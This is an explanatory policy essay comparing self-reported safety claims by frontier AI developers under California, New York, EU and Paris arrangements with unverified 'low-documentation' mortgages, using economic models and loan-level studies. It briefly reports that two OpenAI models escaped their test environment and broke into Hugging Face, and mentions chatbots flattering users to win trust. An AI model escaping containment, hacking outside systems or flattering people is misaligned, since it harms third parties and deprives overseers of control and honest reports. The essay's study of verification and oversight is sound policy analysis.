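# Self-attestation of frontier AI safety and the lessons of unverified mortgage lending

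## What self-attestation is and where AI safety rules rely on it

Self-attestation is a party's own statement that it meets a standard, which others accept without checking. A mortgage applicant who writes an income of $90,000 on the form is self-attesting if the lender never asks for a payslip or tax return. An AI developer is self-attesting when it publishes a report saying that it tested a model for dangerous abilities and kept it contained during the tests, and nobody outside the company sees the test records. In both cases, the reader has to decide how far to trust someone who benefits from being believed.

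In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, US lenders granted many mortgages without checking borrowers' incomes, and those loans left detailed records of who repaid. Safety reporting on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now comes mostly from the developers themselves, under a mix of voluntary pledges and recent laws. Much less is known about how accurate these reports are, so unverified mortgage lending is worth studying for what it can teach about them.

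### Four related terms

Verification means testing a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. A payslip supplied by the borrower is weak evidence because the borrower can alter it, while a tax record that the lender gets directly from the tax authority is much stronger. An outside tester can verify a developer's claim about an AI model by running new tests and reading the raw logs. Reading only excerpts that the developer picked falls short of verification, because the developer controls what the tester sees.

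A misrepresentation is a statement that is false, or that gives a false impression, about something the listener relies on. A borrower who earns $54,000 and reports $90,000 misrepresents their income plainly. An AI developer can do it more subtly, for example by reporting that its model failed a hacking test without mentioning that the testers allowed only one attempt at each task. The report would be true, but readers would think the model is weaker than it is.

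Adverse selection is the tendency of a lax or badly priced arrangement to attract the parties with the most to hide. If a lender charges only slightly more for a loan without proof of income, the offer appeals most to people whose real income would not qualify them. Similarly, if a published pledge earns an AI developer the same public standing as an outside audit, the developer with the worst test results has the strongest reason to prefer the pledge.

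Moral hazard occurs after an arrangement is in place, when a party takes less care or more risk because others cannot see what it does or will bear the loss. A lender that plans to sell a loan to investors within weeks has little reason to spend money checking the borrower's income. An AI developer has a reason to cut its testing short if it would bear only a fraction of the losses from a catastrophe and a competitor is about to release a model.

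### How a low-documentation loan worked

In an ordinary US mortgage application, known as full-documentation, the borrower supplies payslips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender uses them to calculate what share of the borrower's income will go to debt payments. For a low-documentation loan, the lender did the same calculation without requiring some or all of those documents. Suppose a lender allows monthly debts of up to 40% of monthly income, and the loan costs $2,400 a month, so the borrower needs to earn $6,000 a month. Someone who earns $4,500 would fail if the lender checked their documents, because the payment would take 53% of their income, but could pass a low-documentation application by writing down $6,000. Some lenders confirmed that the borrower had the job but didn't verify the salary, and others left income off the form altogether.

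Stated-income loans had a sensible origin. A self-employed builder or restaurant owner may have plenty of money coming in but report little income on a tax return, because business owners deduct expenses such as depreciation that cost them no cash that year. Their income also varies a lot from month to month. The builder would therefore be refused a loan that a salaried clerk with the same ability to pay would get. Lenders who wanted the builder's business accepted a stated income and protected themselves by asking for a good credit record, a larger down payment and a somewhat higher interest rate. They reasoned that the usual documents gave a poor picture of such borrowers' finances, which the borrowers themselves knew better.

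### Safety frameworks and system cards

Frontier developers make their safety claims mainly in two kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. It typically names dangerous abilities, such as giving expert help to someone building a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then describes the tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards required if it has, and who in the company decides on release.

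A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model. It covers the tests the developer ran, the results and the safeguards it added. In the system card, the developer claims that it kept the framework's general promise for that model.

In mortgage lending, the lender set the income rule and the borrower filled in the form. An AI developer usually writes the rule, runs the test and fills in the form, so a reader can doubt both whether the standard was strict enough and whether the developer met it.

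### What the current rules require

Four arrangements show how far lawmakers and governments rely on such documents. The table gives their position in December 2026.

| Arrangement | What a developer must publish or report | Who writes the standard | Who checks the statement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports to the state | The developer, on ten topics listed in the law | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | In force since January 2026 |
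| New York, RAISE Act | The same documents, faster incident reports, and a filing on ownership and contacts | The developer, on the same ten topics | A state office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A model report to the EU's AI Office before release, and reports of serious incidents | Independent experts wrote the Code; developers write their own documents under it | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | Optional; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
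| Paris Call | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Nobody yet; signatories plan a common framework | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Signed 9 November 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they approach ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The framework addresses catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which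 a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

With each new model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing these points is enough. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the tests. A developer that used no outside evaluator can meet the duty on outside evaluation by reporting that it used none. It may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, provided it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full text for five years.

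Developers give some information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The public cannot obtain either kind of report through a records request. The act bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which can bring a fine, and protects employees who report dangers. It gives no agency the power to inspect a model or test whether a system card is accurate.

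Even whether a developer falls under the law depends on the computing power used to develop its model, which outsiders can only estimate. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. The state's Department of Technology must suggest updates to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature told it to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue test for which developers count as large. The final text,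 the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, copies much of SB 53 word for word.

The differences mostly make New York's law a little stricter. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, and they have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A developer needs the state's agreement to set its own timetable for reporting on internal use. The law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that is funded by charges on the large developers and can add reporting requirements.

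New York is still setting up oversight under the act. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It has since opened registration for large developers, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

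Neither final text requires an outside audit, because legislators removed the audit clauses that earlier drafts of both contained. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, and an early version of the New York bill also called for yearly audits. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the general weakening of the California bill to lobbying by the technology industry. In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note that by mid-September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom had signed new legislation relating to independent audits.

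The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers can show that they comply with it by following a Code of Practice or by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The Commission appointed independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted that chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), so people outside the companies set out what a safety process must contain, unlike in California. Developers still write their own frameworks and carry out most of the assessment themselves. Those that sign the Code give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report identifies and analyses the model's systemic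 risks and lists the measures against them, according to the law firm BCLP's note *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The EU also has the strongest means of checking what it receives. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrections and impose fines. The Office has begun with the mildest of these powers, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Its capacity is limited, since the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A developer's model report therefore remains a self-attestation until the Office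 chooses to check it.

OpenAI confirmed that two of its models left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident either. This is partly because the act counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most of its other categories also require serious harm. Regulators thus depended on OpenAI to disclose the break-in and to describe it honestly.

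The newest arrangement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is also the weakest in law. It is a declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and says the list is still open. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Stanciuc also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French group CeSIA thinks it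 is too weak.

Developers who sign commit to disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks are known, and to keep a means of shutting them down. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which requires little of a company that has no such arrangements. But a more general passage, addressed to everyone, contains a promise of compliance with nationally recognised safety standards and credible third-party evaluation. The published French and Dutch versions include verification among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian version has the same sentence without that word.

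### The case for self-attestation

Supporters of these rules do not, on the whole, argue that developers are especially honest. Their case is about timing and knowledge. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe a dilemma for lawmakers. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, and waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making developers produce the evidence. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and obliges them to disclose what they did. Later laws can then draw on a record that would not otherwise exist. (At least one of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

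John Bailey favors mandatory transparency mainly because it is flexible. His report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is titled *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A statute that named particular tests in 2025 might already require tests that every new model passes or that no longer measure anything useful. A developer can rewrite its own framework in weeks. SB 53 requires it to publish the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see that the standard has changed.

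Cost and staffing are also reasons to rely on self-attestation. The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a state office with one full-time employee cannot run its own tests on a frontier model. The builder who could not get a mortgage faced a similar problem. Requiring a fixed set of documents can shut out sound applicants and slow everyone down, and the applicant often knows more than the examiner.

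These are good reasons to let developers design the tests, but weaker reasons to let nobody else look at the results. A builder knows better than any bank what the business earned last year, but the bank can still check with the tax authority. Similarly, an evaluator who could never have trained the model may be able to read the logs and see whether the developer ran the tests it described. The California legislature found that voluntary reporting had been neither consistent nor sufficient across developers, and gave that as its reason for making reporting compulsory. Singer and colleagues consider verification an essential part of the arrangement. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

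## Why unchecked claims are exaggerated and attract weak claimants

Economists have a few simple models of how people behave when others cannot check their claims. One describes a single claimant deciding whether to lie. Others describe a market in which buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, and what the good sellers can do about it.

### The decision to overstate

Suppose a claimant would gain an amount g from a false statement, someone will detect the lie with probability p, and a detected liar pays a penalty F. A claimant who cares only about the average outcome will lie when

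g > pF.

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) applies this inequality to anyone tempted to break a rule. The modern theory goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

Suppose an AI developer has cut a round of safety tests short. If it reports that it finished them, it can release its model a month earlier and earn an extra $20 million. The chance of being caught is 5% and the fine is $100 million. The expected penalty, pF, is therefore $5 million, so lying is profitable. A regulator could remove this incentive by raising pF to $20 million, either by raising the fine to $400 million or by raising the chance of detection to 20%.

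Detecting violations requires inspectors and audits, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, the cheapest policy is therefore to set the highest fine that violators can pay and spend little on catching them. But they also give reasons to set fines lower. Very high fines do real harm to people who dislike risk, because even a small chance of ruin makes them much worse off. Juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty is severe, and violators may work harder to avoid detection. For example, an AI developer that faced an enormous fine for a misleading system card would have more reason to keep embarrassing test results out of its written records.

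High fines also stop working when the claimant cannot pay them. If a start-up owns $50 million, a 5% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of at most $2.5 million, however large the fine. To deter the $20 million lie, the regulator would have to catch it 40% of the time. Polinsky and Shavell note that prison sentences can add deterrence once fines reach this limit, though prison costs society more than a fine does.

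Very large harms create the same difficulty for rich companies. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that the violator takes the full harm into account. If a false safety claim led to $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the chance of detection were 5%, the fine should be $20 billion. If a disaster killed thousands of people, no company could pay the fine, and money could not compensate the dead. To prevent such a disaster, a regulator has to raise the chance of detection and detect the false claim before the harm occurs.

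Claimants also choose how far to exaggerate. A borrower can add $5,000 or $50,000 to their income, and the larger lie is usually easier to spot. A calculating borrower keeps adding until another $1,000 would raise the expected penalty by more than the expected benefit. If the lender checks nothing, the borrower can claim whatever income the loan requires, as long as it looks plausible for their job.

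### How careless sellers displace careful ones

Many people would not lie even if they would gain from it, but competition from those who would lie can drive honest claimants out. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of how this happens, with used cars as the example. An owner knows whether their car is good or a "lemon" (a bad car), but a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they keep them. That lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, which lowers the price and leads more owners to withdraw.

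In Akerlof's example, the whole market disappears. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 want to sell. The average quality on offer is 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to buyers, so nobody pays 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best quarter of those cars drop out too, and the average falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no car is sold.

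The same process could affect AI developers. In another invented example, ten developers each sell one model. A careful developer spends $80 million on a model worth $100 million to customers. A careless one skips most safety work and spends $40 million on a model worth $50 million. Customers know how many developers are careful but not which ones, so they pay the average value for every model.

| Careful developers out of ten | Price ($ million) | Profit of a careful developer | Profit of a careless developer |
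|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 | none exist |
| 9 | 95 | 15 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 75 | −5 | 35 |
| 0 | 50 | none exist | 10 |

When all ten are careful, each earns $20 million. The first developer to cut its safety work earns $55 million, because it saves $40 million and the price falls by only $5 million. The price falls by the same amount for the other nine, who save nothing. Akerlof makes the general point that the rewards of good quality go mainly to the group whose average it raises. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut its safety work, and once fewer than six are careful, those that remain careful lose money on every sale and eventually leave. If all ten cut their safety work, each earns $10 million, half what it would earn if all stayed careful.

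The cuts in safety work are moral hazard, and the departure of careful developers is adverse selection. Akerlof counts the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

The example assumes that customers will pay for safety. They have good reason to pay for a model that doesn't make costly mistakes in their own business, but most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers, so they might pay little to prevent one even if they could see every test result. The reward for preventing catastrophes has to come from elsewhere, such as governments that regulate trusted developers more lightly or engineers who prefer to work for them. If governments and engineers can't tell which safety frameworks are serious, they too will treat every developer as average.

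A lender can't solve the problem just by charging more. Akerlof explains this with medical insurance for people over 65. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthiest customers leave first, so the remaining ones cost more to cover and the premium has to rise again. Similarly, if a mortgage lender charges extra for a loan without proof of income, borrowers who can easily prove their income take the cheaper full-documentation loan. As the extra charge rises, a larger share of the remaining applicants are people whose documents would not have qualified them.

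Akerlof found a real case in Indian villages, where moneylenders charged 15%, 25% or even 50% while the big city banks' best rates were 6% to 10%. He argues that a middleman who borrowed from a bank and undercut the moneylenders would attract the bad borrowers and lose money, because he would not know the villagers personally as the moneylenders did.

Markets have partial remedies, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can stop buying from the company. Frontier developers have well-known names to protect, which gives them a reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to deal with a dangerous ability that no customer will come across until someone misuses it.

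### Disclosure as a way out

In Akerlof's model, sellers of good cars cannot prove their quality. Two papers published in 1981 argue that when sellers can prove it, the problem largely disappears. Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a trustworthy safety test. Customers who know nothing about them expect the average, 60, from each. The developers that scored 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing their scores. The remaining two average 40, so the one that scored 50 publishes as well. Only the developer that scored 30 stays silent, and customers can infer that it did worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

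Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that voluntary disclosure works even with a single seller. In the example, a seller offers apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If the box has no label, the buyer concludes that it is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesperson who may withhold facts but cannot misreport them. Buyers assume that anything withheld is bad, so the salesperson tells them everything.

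This works only if buyers can check a claim afterwards at little or no cost, so that sellers don't dare to lie. Disclosure must also be cheap and in a form that buyers can understand. Buyers must assume the worst when a seller stays silent, which they can do only if they know that the seller has the information. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify.

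Self-attestation does not meet the condition that buyers can check the claim. In the example of the four developers, the one that scored 30 no longer has to stay silent, because it can report 90, and so can the others. Customers learn nothing from four reports of 90, so they go back to paying for the average.

The other conditions are also doubtful for AI. Readers often don't know which tests a developer ran, so they can't tell whether a missing result was bad or the test was never run. This gives a developer a reason to avoid tests it expects to fail. Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts, and finds that the salesperson then reports the most favourable ones. Wary buyers can allow for this by assuming that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one, but few readers of a long system card are likely to be that strict.

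Unravelling can still work for the parts of a safety report that outsiders can check, such as the role of outside evaluators, which SB 53 requires large developers to disclose. An evaluator named in a system card can contradict a false account of its work, so inventing an evaluation is risky for a developer. If a developer reports that it used no outside evaluators, readers can reasonably take that as bad news.

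Real markets unravel only partly. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that sellers often disclose selectively, make bad news hard to find or make their products hard to compare. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them and others often did not. Making labels compulsory then changed what people bought. Prominently displayed hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices. Public report cards on health care providers changed patients' choices, but they also gave providers a reason to select patients by risk.

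*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies may do better by seeming trustworthy than by publishing information users can verify. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users can win their trust without giving them any evidence of its quality. The argument is theoretical, but it describes an easy alternative to disclosure that Grossman's apple seller did not have.

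Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so the maker can offer a warranty against breakdowns. A maker of bad cars would lose money on it. An AI developer could promise to pay for any damage its model causes. That promise would be better evidence of safety than a system card where ordinary damage is concerned, but it would be worth little for a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay.

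### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every claim would restore honesty, but checks cost money. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) works out how two parties should use them. In one example, an investor funds a firm whose profit only its owner can see, though a costly audit would reveal it. If the investor relied on unaudited reports, the owner would always report whichever profit led to the smallest payment. The two therefore agree on a payment that does not depend on what the owner reports. If profits are too low to cover it, the owner says so, an audit follows, and the owner pays less. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, with bankruptcy as the audit.

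The audit therefore targets the report that benefits the person making it. The firm's owner benefits from reporting low profits, a mortgage applicant from reporting a high income, and an AI developer from reporting that a model is safe enough to release. A developer that reports a dangerous result and delays its release has much less reason to lie, so a regulator with few staff could check that report last.

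How many claims are worth checking depends on the cost of each check. In Townsend's insurance example, checking a claim costs a fixed share of the payout. If checks are free, the parties check every claim and the insurance covers every loss. As the cost approaches the full payout, they check fewer claims, until there is no insurance. Cheaper checks therefore make more agreements possible and make claims under existing ones more honest.

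Townsend also shows that random checks can be better than checking every suspicious report. Suppose the developer that could gain $20 million by lying would be fined $100 million if caught, and that a check costs $2 million and is always accurate. If the regulator checks every report, the expected fine for lying is $100 million, far more than is needed to deter it. If the regulator checks a random quarter of reports, the expected fine is $25 million, which is still enough, and the average cost per report falls to $500,000. Harsher fines would allow even fewer checks, although what a claimant can pay again limits the fine.

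Townsend generously assumes that the checks never make mistakes and that the parties stick to the checking plan they agreed on. In practice, a regulator whose checks deter everyone from lying will find nothing wrong year after year, and may be tempted to stop checking to save money. Once developers notice that the checks have stopped, they will again have an incentive to lie.

### An experiment with AI systems of hidden quality

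Even a perfect check is useful only if people act on what it finds. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 online participants, who each made 30 decisions. There were ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. Each correct answer earned about ten US cents.

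The experiment varied the number of lemons in the pool (three, six or nine) and whether participants saw no information about the systems or a label with each system's test accuracy. Each of the six combinations had 50 participants. A low accuracy label always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had a high label because they did well in tests and badly in use. A seventh group of 30 faced nine lemons with full disclosure. They also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could tell exactly which system was good.

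Without any information, participants were slow to learn what kind of market they were in. They handed over too few decisions to AI when lemons were rare and too many when lemons were common. The accuracy labels did not significantly change how often participants used AI, but helped them choose better systems. The table shows how much the labels were worth for each set of ten decisions, and how likely a system with a high label was to be good. The last column shows what that likelihood would be if every lemon could claim a high score.

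| Lemons in the pool of ten | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels | Chance that a high-label system is good | Same chance if every lemon claimed a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 88% | 70% |
| 6 | 24 | 67% | 40% |
| 9 | 8 (not statistically significant) | 25% | 10% |

With three lemons in the pool, the labels' incomplete information led to a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, most systems with a high label were still lemons, and the labels made no clear difference, even though participants needed information most in this market.

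Full disclosure was worth about 91 coins more per ten decisions than no information, the equivalent of three more correct answers. Participants who had full disclosure could always pick an AI system that was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by always using that system. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but did not test these explanations.

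The results apply to people who receive true information for free. No seller in the experiment could lie, hide a score or react to what buyers did, and participants knew how often a lemon would have a high label. The experiment therefore can't show how many developers would make false claims if nobody checked, or how quickly buyers would notice. The last column of the table shows only the calculated worst case, in which every lemon claims a high score, so buyers learn nothing from the label and might as well pick a system at random.

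## What low-documentation mortgages show about borrowers

Many US mortgage borrowers of the 2000s were free to lie, unlike the sellers in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. Researchers have used lenders' records to estimate how much these borrowers exaggerated and how often they fell behind on their payments.

### One bank's loans

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, examined all 721,767 loans that a large US mortgage bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. They had everything the bank recorded about each borrower when it made the loan, and the loan's payment records up to January 2009. They counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower was at least sixty days behind, or if the loan had reached foreclosure or the home had been sold for less than the debt.

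The bank was unusual. About 70% of its loans were low-documentation, compared with 20% in a large national database, and outside firms brought in nearly 90% of its business. By January 2009 about 26% of its loans were delinquent, while the industry average was 10.4%, so its overall delinquency rate is a poor guide to other lenders. Comparisons among its own borrowers are more useful, because the same bank collected all the payments.

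Borrowers applied to the bank directly, through correspondents or, in most cases, through brokers. Correspondents were firms that had worked almost exclusively with the bank for years and followed its lending rules. Brokers sent applications to many lenders and earned a commission on each completed loan. Low-documentation loans became delinquent more often than full-documentation loans in every channel. The delinquency rate was 13.2% among full-documentation borrowers who applied directly and 33.1% among low-documentation borrowers who came through brokers.

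### Borrowers who looked good on paper

A higher delinquency rate does not by itself show that anyone hid anything, because the bank might have knowingly given low-documentation loans to people with poor credit records. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the gap in delinquency between the two kinds of loan into a part the bank could have predicted from its files and a part it could not. They used a Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, a technique from labour economics.

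They first fitted a formula to the full-documentation loans in a channel. It predicts the chance of delinquency from the borrower's credit score, cash savings and income, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the other details on file. They then put the low-documentation borrowers' details into the same formula. The result, D*, is the delinquency rate those borrowers would have had if they had behaved like full-documentation borrowers with the same details. If D(full) and D(low) are the actual rates, then

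D(low) − D(full) = [D* − D(full)] + [D(low) − D*].

The first bracket is the part of the gap that the bank could see, and the second is the rest. Among direct applicants, D(full) was 13.2%, D* about 13.6% and D(low) 18.0%, so the bank could have foreseen about 0.4 points of the 4.8-point gap. The other 4.4 points or so came from information that was missing from its files or false.

| How the borrower reached the bank | Gap in delinquency (percentage points) | Part the bank could see | Part it could not see | Share it could not see |
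|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 91% |
| Through a correspondent | 10.6 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 91% |
| Through a broker | 7.7 | −0.4 | 8.2 | 105% |

Rounding explains the small mismatches. The share for brokers exceeds 100% because their low-documentation borrowers looked slightly safer than their full-documentation borrowers but did much worse. In all three channels, the visible part was too small to distinguish from zero.

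Low-documentation borrowers tended to have higher credit scores and stated incomes, and to borrow less relative to the value of the home. A loan officer who read their applications more carefully would have found no reason to turn them down. To find one, the officer would have needed information that the application did not contain.

The invisible part covers everything relevant that the bank didn't know, so it is not a measure of lying. It can include an insecure job, a large debt to a relative, or a plan to rent out a house that the borrower had promised to live in. It also combines people who were bad risks from the start with people who became bad risks because they got a loan they could not afford.

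Jiang and colleagues used the same technique to compare brokers with the bank's direct lending and got a very different result. Delinquency rates on brokers' loans were 11.2 percentage points higher among full-documentation borrowers and 14.2 points higher among low-documentation borrowers, but the bank's files account for three-quarters of each gap. Brokers were paid according to how many loans they completed, and they brought in visibly weaker borrowers. Correspondents' borrowers were also weaker than direct applicants, and the files account for 90% to 97% of that difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that correspondents hid less from the bank because they had more reason to protect their reputation with it.

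### How far borrowers exaggerated

Among low-documentation borrowers who came through brokers, those who stated higher incomes were more likely to be delinquent, whereas delinquency fell with income among full-documentation borrowers, as one would expect.

Suppose two borrowers have the same credit score and live in similar neighbourhoods, but one reports an income of $6,000 a month and the other $9,000. If payslips confirm both figures, the second borrower can more easily afford the mortgage. If nobody has checked, the second borrower may also earn $6,000, and someone who had to add $3,000 probably wanted a loan beyond their means. Once enough of the high figures are false, a high stated income becomes a sign that the borrower may struggle to repay.

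Income was missing from 9.4% of low-documentation files and from 0.8% of full-documentation files, where the cause was probably clerical error. Among low-documentation loans from brokers, those with no income listed had a delinquency rate six percentage points higher than the rest.

Jiang and colleagues could not see what low-documentation borrowers really earned, so they estimated it. They used 138,515 full-documentation loans to people who were not self-employed to work out how proven income varied with credit score, age, sex, race, neighbourhood income and unemployment, and year. They used these patterns to predict each low-documentation borrower's income, and treated the difference between the stated and predicted figures, which averaged $1,830 a month, as exaggeration. The average borrower's stated income was 28.7% above the prediction, and the median borrower's was 20.0% above.

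The estimate depends on an assumption about who chose which loan:

E(true income | X, low-documentation) ≤ E(true income | X, full-documentation).

Here E means the average and X stands for the borrower's characteristics. The assumption is that low-documentation borrowers did not actually earn more, on average, than full-documentation borrowers with the same characteristics. Jiang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a borrower with a high income usually gains by proving it, because the lender then offers better terms. If they are right, 28.7% is a conservative estimate of the exaggeration, since low-documentation borrowers may have earned less than the formula predicts. If instead many well-paid employees skipped the paperwork to save time, some of the apparent exaggeration was real salary.

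The assumption is least convincing for the self-employed. A builder whose tax return understates the firm's earnings has a good reason to choose a low-documentation loan and may earn more than a builder who can document all their income. Jiang and colleagues therefore left self-employed borrowers out of the estimate.

Another weakness is that the formula explains only 6.9% of the variation in proven incomes. It can't identify individual liars, because a nurse whose stated income is far above the prediction may have a second job. Prediction errors largely cancel out in an average over many thousands of borrowers, but any systematic difference between the two groups would remain.

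Jiang and colleagues checked this against delinquency. An income above the predicted level was associated with slightly less delinquency among full-documentation borrowers, whose incomes were proven, but with more among brokers' low-documentation borrowers. This reversal is hard to explain unless many of the unproven incomes were false. A cruder comparison, of borrowers' incomes with their neighbourhood average, put the exaggeration at 16% to 19% or more.

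They also estimated that, among brokers' low-documentation loans, one standard deviation more exaggeration (a typical difference between borrowers) went with 1.4 percentage points more delinquency when loans had identical terms, and 4.0 points more when terms could differ. The larger figure is about half the gap between low- and full-documentation loans in that channel. It is the better guide to the harm because borrowers exaggerate to get larger loans. But it is still a correlation based on estimated incomes, so half is only a plausible estimate of how much of the gap is due to lying.

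### The price of an unverified income

A lender that knows some applicants are lying can charge everyone in the group more. Jiang and colleagues found that the bank charged low-documentation borrowers only 8 to 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than similar full-documentation borrowers, depending on the type and date of the loan. A borrower who would have paid 6.5% with documents paid at most 6.8% without them.

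Jiang and colleagues found that the bank charged a premium of 24 basis points on fixed-rate low-documentation loans, which they estimate at $46 a month on a median-sized loan. Low-documentation borrowers were 9.4 percentage points more likely to become delinquent than other borrowers with the same recorded details. The premium was only 30 basis points on fixed-rate loans made after July 2007, when two hedge funds had already disclosed huge losses on risky mortgages. The researchers conclude that the interest rate did not cover the risk, although they could not see the fees borrowers paid or the prices at which the bank sold its loans.

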